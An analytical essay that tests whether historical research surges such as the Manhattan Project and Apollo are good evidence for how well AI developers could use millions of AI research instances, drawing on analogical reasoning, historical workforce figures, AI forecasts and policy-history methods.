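# Judging whether historical research surges are a guide to AI research automation

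## What it means for a historical case to transfer to AI research

A research surge is a rapid, deliberate expansion of the workforce devoted to one technical goal. The two best-known examples are American: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Each employed hundreds of thousands of people within a few years. People who think about the future of AI cite these programmes as precedents for a different kind of surge, in which AI developers would set millions of copies of a model to work on research, including research into better AI. Whether the programmes are a good guide depends on what made them work and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

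### Source case, target and transfer

An argument from a past episode to a new situation is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: S resembles T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something close to Q. Here S, the source case, is a past episode, and T, the target, is the present or future situation that the conclusion is about. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the support for it may be strong or very slight.

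A conclusion transfers from a source case to a target case if what made it true in the source also holds in the target. Saylor Academy's *Analogical Arguments* gives an everyday example. A driver has owned several Subarus, all of them reliable, and expects the next new one to be reliable too. A car's reliability depends on the quality of its parts and assembly, which a manufacturer can change without changing the name on the car. The expectation is therefore only as good as the driver's grounds for thinking that the new car has parts and assembly like those of the old ones.

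Counting similarities cannot settle whether that condition holds. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, so the strength of an analogy depends heavily on which resemblances are known to be irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but this logical similarity gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, so judgements of relevance have to come from knowledge of the subject.

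In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a two-column table, with the source case in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations link matching items across the columns, as when two cars carry the same badge. Vertical relations hold within a column, as when good assembly makes a car reliable. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as too strict and gives Benjamin Franklin as one counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of a strong correlation between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but no causal link, and he called for an experiment.

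An analyst can support a transfer in two ways. One is to identify the causes at work in the historical case and look for them in AI research. The other is to show, without knowing the causes, that a feature has accompanied certain others so regularly that it will probably do so again. The second way requires more than one or two famous cases.

### The surge argument and its three claims

The surge argument, in full, runs as follows.

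1. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each put hundreds of thousands of people to work on one technical goal within a few years, and each reached its goal.
2. AI developers will be able to run millions of AI research instances, that is, running copies of an AI model that do research tasks.
3. These instances resemble the workers of the past programmes in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore AI developers can use millions of AI research instances well.

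Whether a historical case transfers depends mostly on whether it resembles AI research. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. An AI instance would therefore have to hold the same place in its research programme as the human worker held in the historical one, even if it is unlike a person in other ways. In both programmes, somebody would divide the problem into tasks, the worker would complete one, and somebody would check the result and fit it to the rest.

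According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already described a future on nearly this scale, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. That scenario extends present gains in efficiency. The surge argument would add historical evidence that an organisation can put so much labour to good use. Other writing uses the Manhattan Project only to illustrate speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, conveys what faster progress would feel like by imagining the discoveries of the last century at ten times the pace, with the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the first bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. No conclusion about the usefulness of AI labour depends on that example.

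To "use well" a workforce of millions can mean three things, and the surge argument needs all of them.

- Possibility: a developer can use so large a workforce on one goal at all.
- Speed: the developer can take that workforce on as quickly as the past programmes took on theirs.
- Yield: research output rises as the workforce grows.

The possibility claim is the easiest to support with a precedent. Apollo alone is enough to challenge the view that no organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of people towards one technical goal. According to textbook guidelines for analogies, a weaker conclusion is easier to support, but an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two domains. These guidelines can conflict. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued from the other planets' similarities to the Earth that they might have inhabitants. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later found the argument "not unplausible"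 because it claimed so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The possibility claim is open to both reactions, because it is modest but nobody has yet observed an organisation directing the research of millions of AI instances towards one goal.

A workforce total does not help assess the speed claim unless it comes with dates. Even then, different things determine how fast a human workforce and a set of AI instances can grow. The Manhattan Project had to find, move, house and train its people. A developer with idle chips can start more instances almost immediately, but it cannot build a data centre that quickly, and it still has to find useful tasks for the new instances and a way to check their work. Past hiring rates may therefore understate how fast a developer can start instances and overstate how fast it can put them to use.

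The yield claim needs the most evidence, because it is about how output changes with the size of the workforce, and one programme's result shows what happened at only one size. Suppose a programme reaches its goal in three years with 100,000 people. Output may have risen in proportion to the workforce, in which case 50,000 people would have needed six years. Or the last 50,000 people may have added nothing, in which case half the workforce would have finished just as soon. The programme's success is consistent with both accounts. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to compare programmes of different sizes, or one programme at different sizes, with other conditions held steady. Conversely, a laboratory that doubled its output when it grew from 50 researchers to 100 would be evidence for yield at that scale, but would not show whether a million researchers could be used.

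### AI research instances and their work at the end of 2026

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To run it, a developer loads the file onto chips in a data centre. A running copy working on research tasks is called an AI research instance. The developer pays for training once and can then load the file onto as many machines as it has, so each further instance requires only hardware and electricity. Every copy starts with the same skills and blind spots. The number of copies can grow as developers get more hardware for running models and as each copy needs less of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that these two trends together could multiply the "AI population" about 25-fold a year.

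When AI systems do this work, they mostly do it as agents, instances that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents write research code, repair infrastructure and monitor experiments, and many researchers run several at once. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over a recent six-month period, people had to step in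 at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September. It wrote that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their next versions, and it set out a way to measure how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, summarised the company's later stock-market filing, in which Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates evaluations and safety audits, according to the filing, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its safety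 policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Developers have an interest in how such figures look, and outsiders can check few of them. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It concluded that people remain in control and that most of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the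 evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He added that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

These reports already show why possibility, speed and yield need to be judged separately. OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in hours worked within a few months, which is some evidence for speed, and for possibility at a scale of a few agents per researcher, but does not measure yield. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure of 3.1 counts work handed to agents, not researchers replaced. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate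 become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a whole process gains from speeding up one part. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast, however many instances the developer adds.

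### Why the answer matters for plans to automate research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It argues for building one partly on the grounds that it could do safety research, including on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The company also concedes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Such a plan relies on the yield claim holding for safety research in particular. If extra instances speed up capability research but add little to safety research, more AI labour will widen the gap between the two, which the plan was meant to close.

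Anthropic adopted a more specific measure on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay on pacing AI development. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, but can use it for safety, security and alignment work in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. Even if it draws the line fairly, the head start will be of much use to safety research only if safety teams can put many instances to work within days and their findings increase with the number of instances. The surge argument makes both claims about AI labour in general.

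The remedy also depends on which claim is false. If organisations are slow to absorb AI instances, a developer that wants AI help with safety research should start preparing tasks and checks early. If additional instances yield little, the developer should spend on whatever limits the work, perhaps reviewers or computing power for experiments, before paying for more instances. If no organisation can use millions of instances on one goal, safety plans should assume a much smaller workforce.

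### Methods for testing the argument

Several methods help assess these claims. The simplest, from policy history, is to list the similarities and differences between the source case and the target before drawing any conclusion. An analyst can also trace what caused past programmes to succeed, then check whether AI research has the support factors, which are the conditions a cause needs to have its usual effect. A forecaster who takes the outside view uses the outcomes of a set of past cases, called a reference class, as the starting estimate for the new one. Another method scores several source cases for their similarity to the target and combines their results, so that the answer doesn't depend on one famous programme. A range test compares a projection with the spread of the historical data to find out whether the projection still rests on evidence or only on the formula used to extend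 the data. Economists' estimates of how research output changes with the number of researchers also provide direct evidence on the yield claim. All of this work needs comparable counts of past workers and projected AI instances.

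## What the figures for past workforces and projected AI instances count

The surge argument compares the workforce of a past programme with the number of AI instances a developer could run. Published counts for the Manhattan Project range from about 125,000 to about 610,000 people, and the usual figure of 400,000 for Apollo includes many people who worked on other parts of the American space programme. Forecasts of AI instances vary even more, partly because some forecasters count running copies of a model while others count the human researchers those copies could replace.

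### Peak staff and total hires on the Manhattan Project

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel. The workforce peaked at 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944, about 22 months into the build-up.

The number of hires was several times larger than the number of people employed at any one time, because workers kept leaving. Turnover averaged 20% a month during the construction of Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, so a typical worker stayed for about five months. At Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, monthly turnover was 17% among construction workers and 6.6% among the people who ran the plants. Three people resigned from Hanford for every one dismissed, and illness was the most common reason for resigning. By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about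 610,000 hires, a figure Wellerstein read off a graph, and more than 560,000 people had left.

Wellerstein had no exact figure for the war years. He assumed that the Manhattan Project replaced about 17% of its staff each month, which roughly reproduced the known total number of hires, and then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945. That left about 485,000 hires. One reader objected that turnover rose after the war ended, so the wartime rate may have been lower than the average. If so, the estimate is too high. Wellerstein replied that the workforce was at its largest well before the war ended, so even a lower rate would have meant many departures. He also allowed that some people may have been hired more than once, in which case fewer than 485,000 people were hired.

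The surge argument should use peak workforce, because a forecast of a million AI instances means a million running at once. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at not much more than 125,000 people, and the figure of "hundreds of thousands" counts everyone it employed over its whole life. A lifetime count would make even less sense for AI, since a developer can start a new copy for each small task and shut it down minutes later.

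Most of the 125,310 people employed at the Manhattan Project's peak were not doing research. Construction staff peaked in early 1944, and after that most of the work was running the plants. The employment graph shows a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the peak, at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. That is not a full count of the project's researchers, because scientists also worked elsewhere, at Columbia University for example. Still, the total is mainly evidence that an organisation could recruit builders and plant operators very quickly, and much weaker evidence of how many researchers one project can use.

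### Apollo and the rest of NASA

The standard source for Apollo workforce figures is *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976). It gives approximate numbers for 30 June of each year and includes people NASA employed through contracts, who far outnumbered its own staff.

| June | Contractor staff | NASA staff | Total | Scientists and engineers in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
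| 1960 | 36,500 | 10,200 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
| 1962 | 115,500 | 23,700 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
| 1964 | 347,100 | 32,500 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 376,700 | 34,300 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 360,000 | 36,000 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
| 1968 | 211,200 | 35,000 | 246,200 | 65,100 |

The total grew almost ninefold in five years. It then fell by 40% in the three years to June 1968, more than a year before the first landing, as Apollo moved from building equipment to flying it.

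These numbers cover everything NASA did, including aeronautics, scientific satellites and planetary probes, but accounts of Apollo often treat them as the programme's own. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, for instance, describes the rise from 36,500 to 376,700 as growth in the contractor staff working on Apollo. The 1960 figure also predates the goal of a Moon landing, which President Kennedy called for in May 1961.

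Van Nimmen and colleagues also break the total down by programme office. In June 1965 manned space flight accounted for 69.3% of it, or about 285,000 people. This is a better figure for Apollo but still a rough one, because it includes Gemini, the two-person flights that came before Apollo. It also leaves out robotic Moon probes such as Ranger and Surveyor, which NASA's leaders justified as support for the landing.

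James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, gave a higher total in his chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a history edited for the agency by Cortright (1975). He put the workforce at Apollo's peak at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centres and 10,000 in universities. That makes 433,000, or 22,000 more than the 1965 total. Webb too seems to have been counting the whole agency. He wrote that the total had fallen by 190,000 by 1969, which would leave 243,000, close to the 246,200 that Van Nimmen and colleagues give for all of NASA in 1968.

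Nearly all of the gap is in industry, where the 1965 breakdown implies about 370,000 people and Webb gives 390,000. Neither book explains the difference. Webb may have used a count from a different month, since a peak between two Junes would not appear in the annual figures. There is slight evidence for this in the count of NASA's own staff, which was about 33,600 in December 1965, closer to Webb's number than the 34,300 of that June. The gap is only about 5% of the total. Counting the whole of NASA as Apollo matters far more, because it adds over 100,000 people.

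The popular figure is close to both totals. In *Apollo 11 moon landing had thousands working behind scenes*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, Dunn said the landing took 400,000 people, including mechanics, divers, seamstresses and secretaries.

### How many were scientists and engineers

For AI instances that do research, the closest match in the NASA figures is the number of scientists and engineers. In June 1965 there were 86,100 of them, 20.9% of the total workforce. Their number peaked at 91,700 a year later, and their share stayed between about 21% and 26% throughout the 1960s.

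According to Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), NASA counted people in this group if their main job was to do or direct technical work that normally required a four-year degree in engineering, mathematics or a natural science. The group included statisticians but not social scientists, and it was unclear whether computer programmers belonged. The definition covers design, testing and supervision as well as research, so 86,100 is an upper limit on the number of researchers.

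Scientists and engineers made up about two-fifths of NASA's own staff but only a fifth of its contractors' staff. According to Levine, the agency contracted out most of the work and needed qualified people to direct and monitor it. In 1966 NASA had one scientist or engineer of its own for every 5.5 employed by contractors.

Manned space flight accounted for 65.3% of the scientists and engineers in 1965, or about 56,000 people. That is about one-seventh of the 400,000 people said to have worked on Apollo, and it is the better estimate of how much technical labour the programme absorbed.

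Most of these people had also done technical work before. About 70% of the scientists and engineers whom NASA itself hired in the early 1960s came from industry or other parts of the federal government. On Levine's figures, the space programme accounted for about 5.4% of national demand for scientists and engineers at the start of 1965. Apollo's headcount therefore consists largely of people drawn from other work, whereas AI instances are labour that did not exist before.

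### Projected numbers of AI instances

Forecasters of AI labour estimate how much computing power a developer will have, decide what share will go to running models, and divide that share by what one copy needs at a given speed. Each step can change the estimated number of copies severalfold.

The *Compute Forecast*, a background paper for the scenario *AI 2027*, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about one million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. It defines this speed as 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at about 10 words per second. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, and the experiments they run would use 35%. The projected million is partly a guess about how the company would divide its computing power, because giving 12% to the copies would allow two million at the same speed.

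Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much larger number in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that by 2027 developers could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, which is a little over one word per second because a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. *AI 2027* assumes that people think about eight times faster, so the same AI's speed relative to a human is about eight times higher under Aschenbrenner's assumption.

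Aschenbrenner also pointed out that a developer can run fewer copies at higher speed, for instance one million copies at about 100 times human speed. These would do the same total amount of thinking as 100 million copies at human speed, with a headcount a hundred times smaller.

Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rests on similar reasoning. He expected that the hardware used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the number of instances on the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

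Later work has revised some of the inputs. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, used newer data on chips and data centres from the research group Epoch AI. They found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. They did not calculate how this would affect the number of instances.

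*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets its figure of 25-fold yearly growth by multiplying a 2.5-fold increase in computing power for running models by a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. The tenfold figure is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The paper starts with a hypothetical 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, who would number 2.5 million after a year of 25-fold growth. In the paper's conservative scenario, where research effort grows fivefold a year, there would be the equivalent of 500,000.

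The largest AI workforce that a developer has reported is Anthropic's, which the company said in September 2026 was about 30,000 agents running at once. That is 3% of the million copies in *AI 2027*, and people still direct these agents, whereas the copies in the scenario are superintelligent. The "millions" in the surge argument therefore come entirely from forecasts.

### Who argues from past surges

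None of these forecasts depends on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The forecasters calculate how many instances the hardware could run, and most expect those instances to be useful because they expect the models to be very capable. Writers on AI who do use the two programmes as a measure usually compare spending.

Levin and Maas come closest to an argument from precedent in their 2020 conference paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They ask how anyone could tell when a crash programme could achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. They note that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics facilities all succeeded through large-scale engineering, and they see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different.

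Every project on that list was completed, so the list is weak evidence about what a new project will do. The authors also mention a failure, in which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 pursuing what they would now call AGI, having misjudged how close it was.

Levin and Maas also argue that a large effort can greatly speed up work on a problem only once the problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. They think that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because the science was too immature for anyone to divide the problem this way. Their argument concerns the effort to build AGI, and they do not ask whether an organisation could then use millions of AI instances as researchers.

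They calculate that each programme took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The international fusion reactor ITER, by comparison, costs just under $2 billion a year. Berg and Ho make the same kind of conversion but get 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion, and 0.8% for NASA at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion.

The figures in the two papers are more consistent than they seem. The later paper gives a higher dollar value for 0.4% of American GDP because GDP had grown in current dollars. The doubled share for Apollo probably comes from counting all of NASA, since only about half of the agency's budget went directly to human spaceflight. Counting all of NASA also inflates Apollo's headcount.

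Berg and Ho estimate that if the government also pooled the computing power of private companies, such a budget would buy a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. This estimate concerns chips and electricity, and does not imply a number of human or AI workers. Even in the original programmes, money and labour did not match closely. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak but, by Wellerstein's estimate, only about 0.2% of the labour force.

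None of these authors, then, argues from a past headcount to a projected number of instances. The four-step surge argument is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe for the size of past workforces to be evidence about AI labour. It is worth spelling out because comparisons with the Manhattan Project are common. In November 2024, for example, a commission advising the US Congress made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI its top recommendation. But Levin and Maas and the forecasters base their conclusions on other grounds, so an objection to the reconstruction is not necessarily an objection to them.

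### Converting instances into effective research labour

To compare AI instances with human workers, an analyst needs a common unit. Effective research labour is a count of workers or instances adjusted for speed, hours worked and the share of work that is usable. For AI instances the calculation is:

effective research labour = instances × relative speed × relative hours × usable share

Relative speed is how much work an AI instance does in an hour, compared with a human researcher. Relative hours is how many hours the instance runs per week, compared with how many the researcher works. The usable share is how much of the instance's work is good enough to use, relative to the researcher's, so a value of 1 means their work is equally usable. The result is a number of full-time human researchers.

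Anthropic's 30,000 agents can serve as an example. The other three values are illustrative, and none of them is a measurement. Suppose that each agent works five times as fast as a person. Suppose also that it runs all 168 hours of the week against a person's 40, which gives relative hours of 4.2. Finally, suppose that a tenth of its work is usable. Then

30,000 × 5 × 4.2 × 0.1 = 63,000

so the agents would do the work of 63,000 full-time researchers. The result depends heavily on the usable share, which is the hardest of the four values to measure.

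| Usable share | Effective research labour of 30,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 31,500 |
| 0.1 | 63,000 |
| 0.25 | 157,500 |
| 0.5 | 315,000 |

With these values for speed and hours, an agent is equivalent to one researcher when just under 5% of its work is usable. If about 14% is usable, the 30,000 agents would match all the scientists and engineers who worked for NASA and its contractors in 1965. If only 1% is usable, they would amount to less than a tenth of that workforce.

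Published figures on AI labour rarely show what share of the work is usable. OpenAI's count of the tasks in which people had to step in, for example, doesn't measure this, because an agent that needed one short correction may still have produced entirely usable work, and one that needed no help may have finished a task that nobody needed. A direct estimate would require following a sample of agent work and recording how much of it the researchers kept and how long they spent checking and repairing it.

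Relative hours are easier to estimate, but 4.2 is close to the maximum when the comparison is with a 40-hour week. An agent that spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish has relative hours of 2.1, which halves the result to 31,500. Most scientists at Los Alamos worked six days a week, according to Cindy Kelly of the Atomic Heritage Foundation in a comment on Wellerstein's article. A comparison with a 48-hour week also lowers the factor, from 4.2 to 3.5.

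A count of AI instances is also less definite than a count of people. An agent can delegate parts of its task to other agents, so ten instances may be working on what a manager would consider one job. If nine of them only search files for the tenth, counting all ten as researchers overstates the workforce. An analyst can correct for this by counting only the lead agents or by lowering the usable share, but should not do both.

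The formula measures labour, so it doesn't show whether the claim about yield is true. If a thousand instances all try the same idea, each may do usable work, but together they achieve little more than one would.

### Counting speed and hours twice

Many published figures already include one or more of the four factors, and multiplying by the same factor again can greatly inflate the result. Analysts therefore have to check what a figure includes before using it.

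Aschenbrenner's 100 million is a number of human-researcher equivalents, so it already includes speed. Multiplying it by 100 because AI researchers might run at 100 times human speed would count speed twice and give 10 billion, which is a hundred times too many. The 100,000 AI researchers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* need no conversion, because the paper measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. This measure includes speed, hours and quality.

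The million copies in *AI 2027* are different because they are a count of instances, with the speed given separately. Multiplying by that speed, 50 times a person's, gives 50 million. Words per second doesn't depend on how long the machine runs, so it is correct to multiply by relative hours as well, which gives 210 million before any allowance for the usable share. But this is a speed of thinking, and an agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person while waiting for the same experiments will not do 50 times as much research.

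A speed based on finished work may already include the agent's longer hours. Suppose an agent completes in one calendar week what takes a researcher 21 weeks. If the agent ran day and night, the factor of 21 already combines a speed of 5 with relative hours of 4.2. Applying the 4.2 again would inflate the 63,000 researchers in the example above to 264,600.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday already includes the hours of all its agents, so converting it to effective labour requires multiplying only by the agents' relative speed and the usable share of their work. If the agents worked at five times human speed and a tenth of their work was usable, they would add about one and a half days of effective labour to each day worked by a person.

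## Listing likenesses and differences, the method from policy history

Officials who have to decide quickly often compare the current situation with one they remember. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers, found that their students knew little history but constantly used it to support decisions they already favoured. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May set out short exercises, called "mini-methods", for examining such a comparison before acting on it. Four of these form a procedure that an analyst can apply to the surge argument.

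### The procedure in four steps

The analyst starts by sorting beliefs about the present situation into lists of what is known, unclear and presumed. Known items are established facts, unclear items are questions that nobody can yet answer, and presumed items are beliefs that people act on without having established them. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the exercise makes officials ask what their problem is before they ask what they can do quickly.

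Next, the analyst lists the likenesses and differences between then and now for each analogy that has come up. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports that May advised further discussion whenever people could not name at least three of each. Neustadt and May's example is President Truman's response to the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950. Truman compared it with the aggression of Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. Neustadt and May supported his decision to send troops. But the League of Nations had failed in the 1930s to stop aggressors and restore the old borders, so even a sound comparison supported only driving the invaders back. Truman went on to invade the North, China entered the war, and its army pushed the Americans back to the middle of the peninsula. A list of differences might have shown him that invading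 the North went well beyond the lesson he had drawn.

The third step is the Goldberg rule, named after Avram Goldberg, the head of a supermarket chain, who advised asking "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?". The analyst draws a timeline from the start of the issue, then adds who did what, where and why. The Carter administration skipped this step in 1979, when it learned of a Soviet combat unit in Cuba and didn't ask when the unit had arrived. A senator demanded the unit's withdrawal, and an arms treaty awaiting a Senate vote lost months of support because of the dispute. Officials later discovered that the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962.

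Finally, the analyst asks what new facts would overturn each presumption. Neustadt and May named this step "Alexander's question" after a doctor who put it to a government committee in 1976. They also recommended asking experts for odds. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 5% and another at 40%, each has to explain why, and the explanations expose the assumptions behind the numbers.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

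Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a type of influenza found in pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, and two weeks later President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December, but the pandemic never came. Joseph Califano, health secretary in the next administration, asked Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong, and their report became *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

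When the advisers met, they knew that the virus had infected soldiers at one base and that manufacturers could grow a vaccine in hens' eggs. It was unclear whether the virus would spread or how severe it would be. The list of presumptions was much longer. Neustadt and Fineberg found that the plan assumed, among other things, that:

- one dose would be enough for each person;
- the public would accept the vaccine in unprecedented numbers;
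- state health departments could carry out the programme;
- Congress would not need to pass a law on liability;
- stockpiling the vaccine would serve no purpose.

Several of these presumptions were wrong. The right dose for children turned out to be uncertain, some states were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement, and Congress had to pass a liability law after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers.

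The comparison with 1918 had some basis. The two viruses seemed to be related, both had spread among young soldiers, and most younger people probably had no immunity. But in 1976 doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza, manufacturers could make a vaccine, and no world war was moving troops between continents. The virus had also not appeared outside Fort Dix. The 1976 outbreak could also be compared with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which were both much milder than 1918.

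Asking for the story would have separated two decisions, ordering the vaccine and starting mass vaccination. David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control, gave his superiors about two weeks to approve the whole plan. Only the order had to meet that deadline, because manufacturers needed time to buy eggs and prepare the virus. Mass vaccination could have waited, and Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made it depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if the vaccine had already been available, they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing.

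Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked the committee what information would change its mind, such as whether every case was mild, whether only the Fort Dix soldiers had caught the virus, or when and where further outbreaks occurred. The committee never answered. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, although almost everyone who advised Sencer thought one probably would not happen.

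One committee member later explained the group's reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four outcomes: a pandemic with or without a programme, and no pandemic with or without one. He counted only a pandemic without a programme as a loss. This leaves out the harm of vaccinating a country against a disease that never arrives, including side effects and damage to public trust in health officials. But The Hedgehog Review (2020) describes Ford's choice as one between a vaccine that would certainly harm some people and a virus that might kill far more. Officials could therefore reasonably accept some risk of a false alarm, but they still needed to ask how large that risk was.

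It is hard to know how much difference the procedure would have made. Neustadt and Fineberg conceded that officials with 1918 in mind would have gone ahead with the programme in some form, and that the case for a narrower one benefited from hindsight. Neustadt also helped design the procedure and chose the cases that illustrate it.

The book's main example of success, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, has a similar weakness as evidence. President Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies closely and dropped weak ones, such as the Suez crisis of 1956. But this was one of many habits that may have helped, and Donato, who recommends the method, thinks it would be simplistic to say that good use of history ended the crisis. These cases show how to carry out the method but do not measure how much it improves decisions.

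### How policymakers choose their analogies

Policymakers still use history most often by drawing analogies, according to FPRI (2016), an American foreign-policy institute. Brookings (2016) reports that many scholars have found that policymakers think about the past selectively and uncritically.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to study in detail the Johnson administration's decisions in 1965 to begin bombing North Vietnam and then to send large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong argues that analogies helped officials define the situation, judge what was at stake and find a response. In his account, analogies then helped officials assess each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers.

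In Khong's account, the Korean War was the most influential analogy. It suggested that South Vietnam was the victim of outside aggression, that American forces could repel it, and that too strong an attack on the North would bring in China, as in 1950. These lessons help explain why Johnson intervened but chose gradual bombing and a limited build-up over the heavier options that military leaders wanted. Officials also used the analogy in private, which Khong takes as evidence that it shaped their decision rather than only justifying it afterwards. He adds that a general wish to stand firm does not explain why they chose one form of intervention over another.

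Vietnam's likeness to Korea was obvious but shallow. Both countries were in Asia, and both had a communist north and a non-communist south. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that the differences mattered more. South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and was fighting an insurgency. Most of his colleagues kept the analogy anyway. Khong explains this with findings from psychology that people tend to recall past cases that look like the present one on the surface, and then interpret new information to fit those cases.

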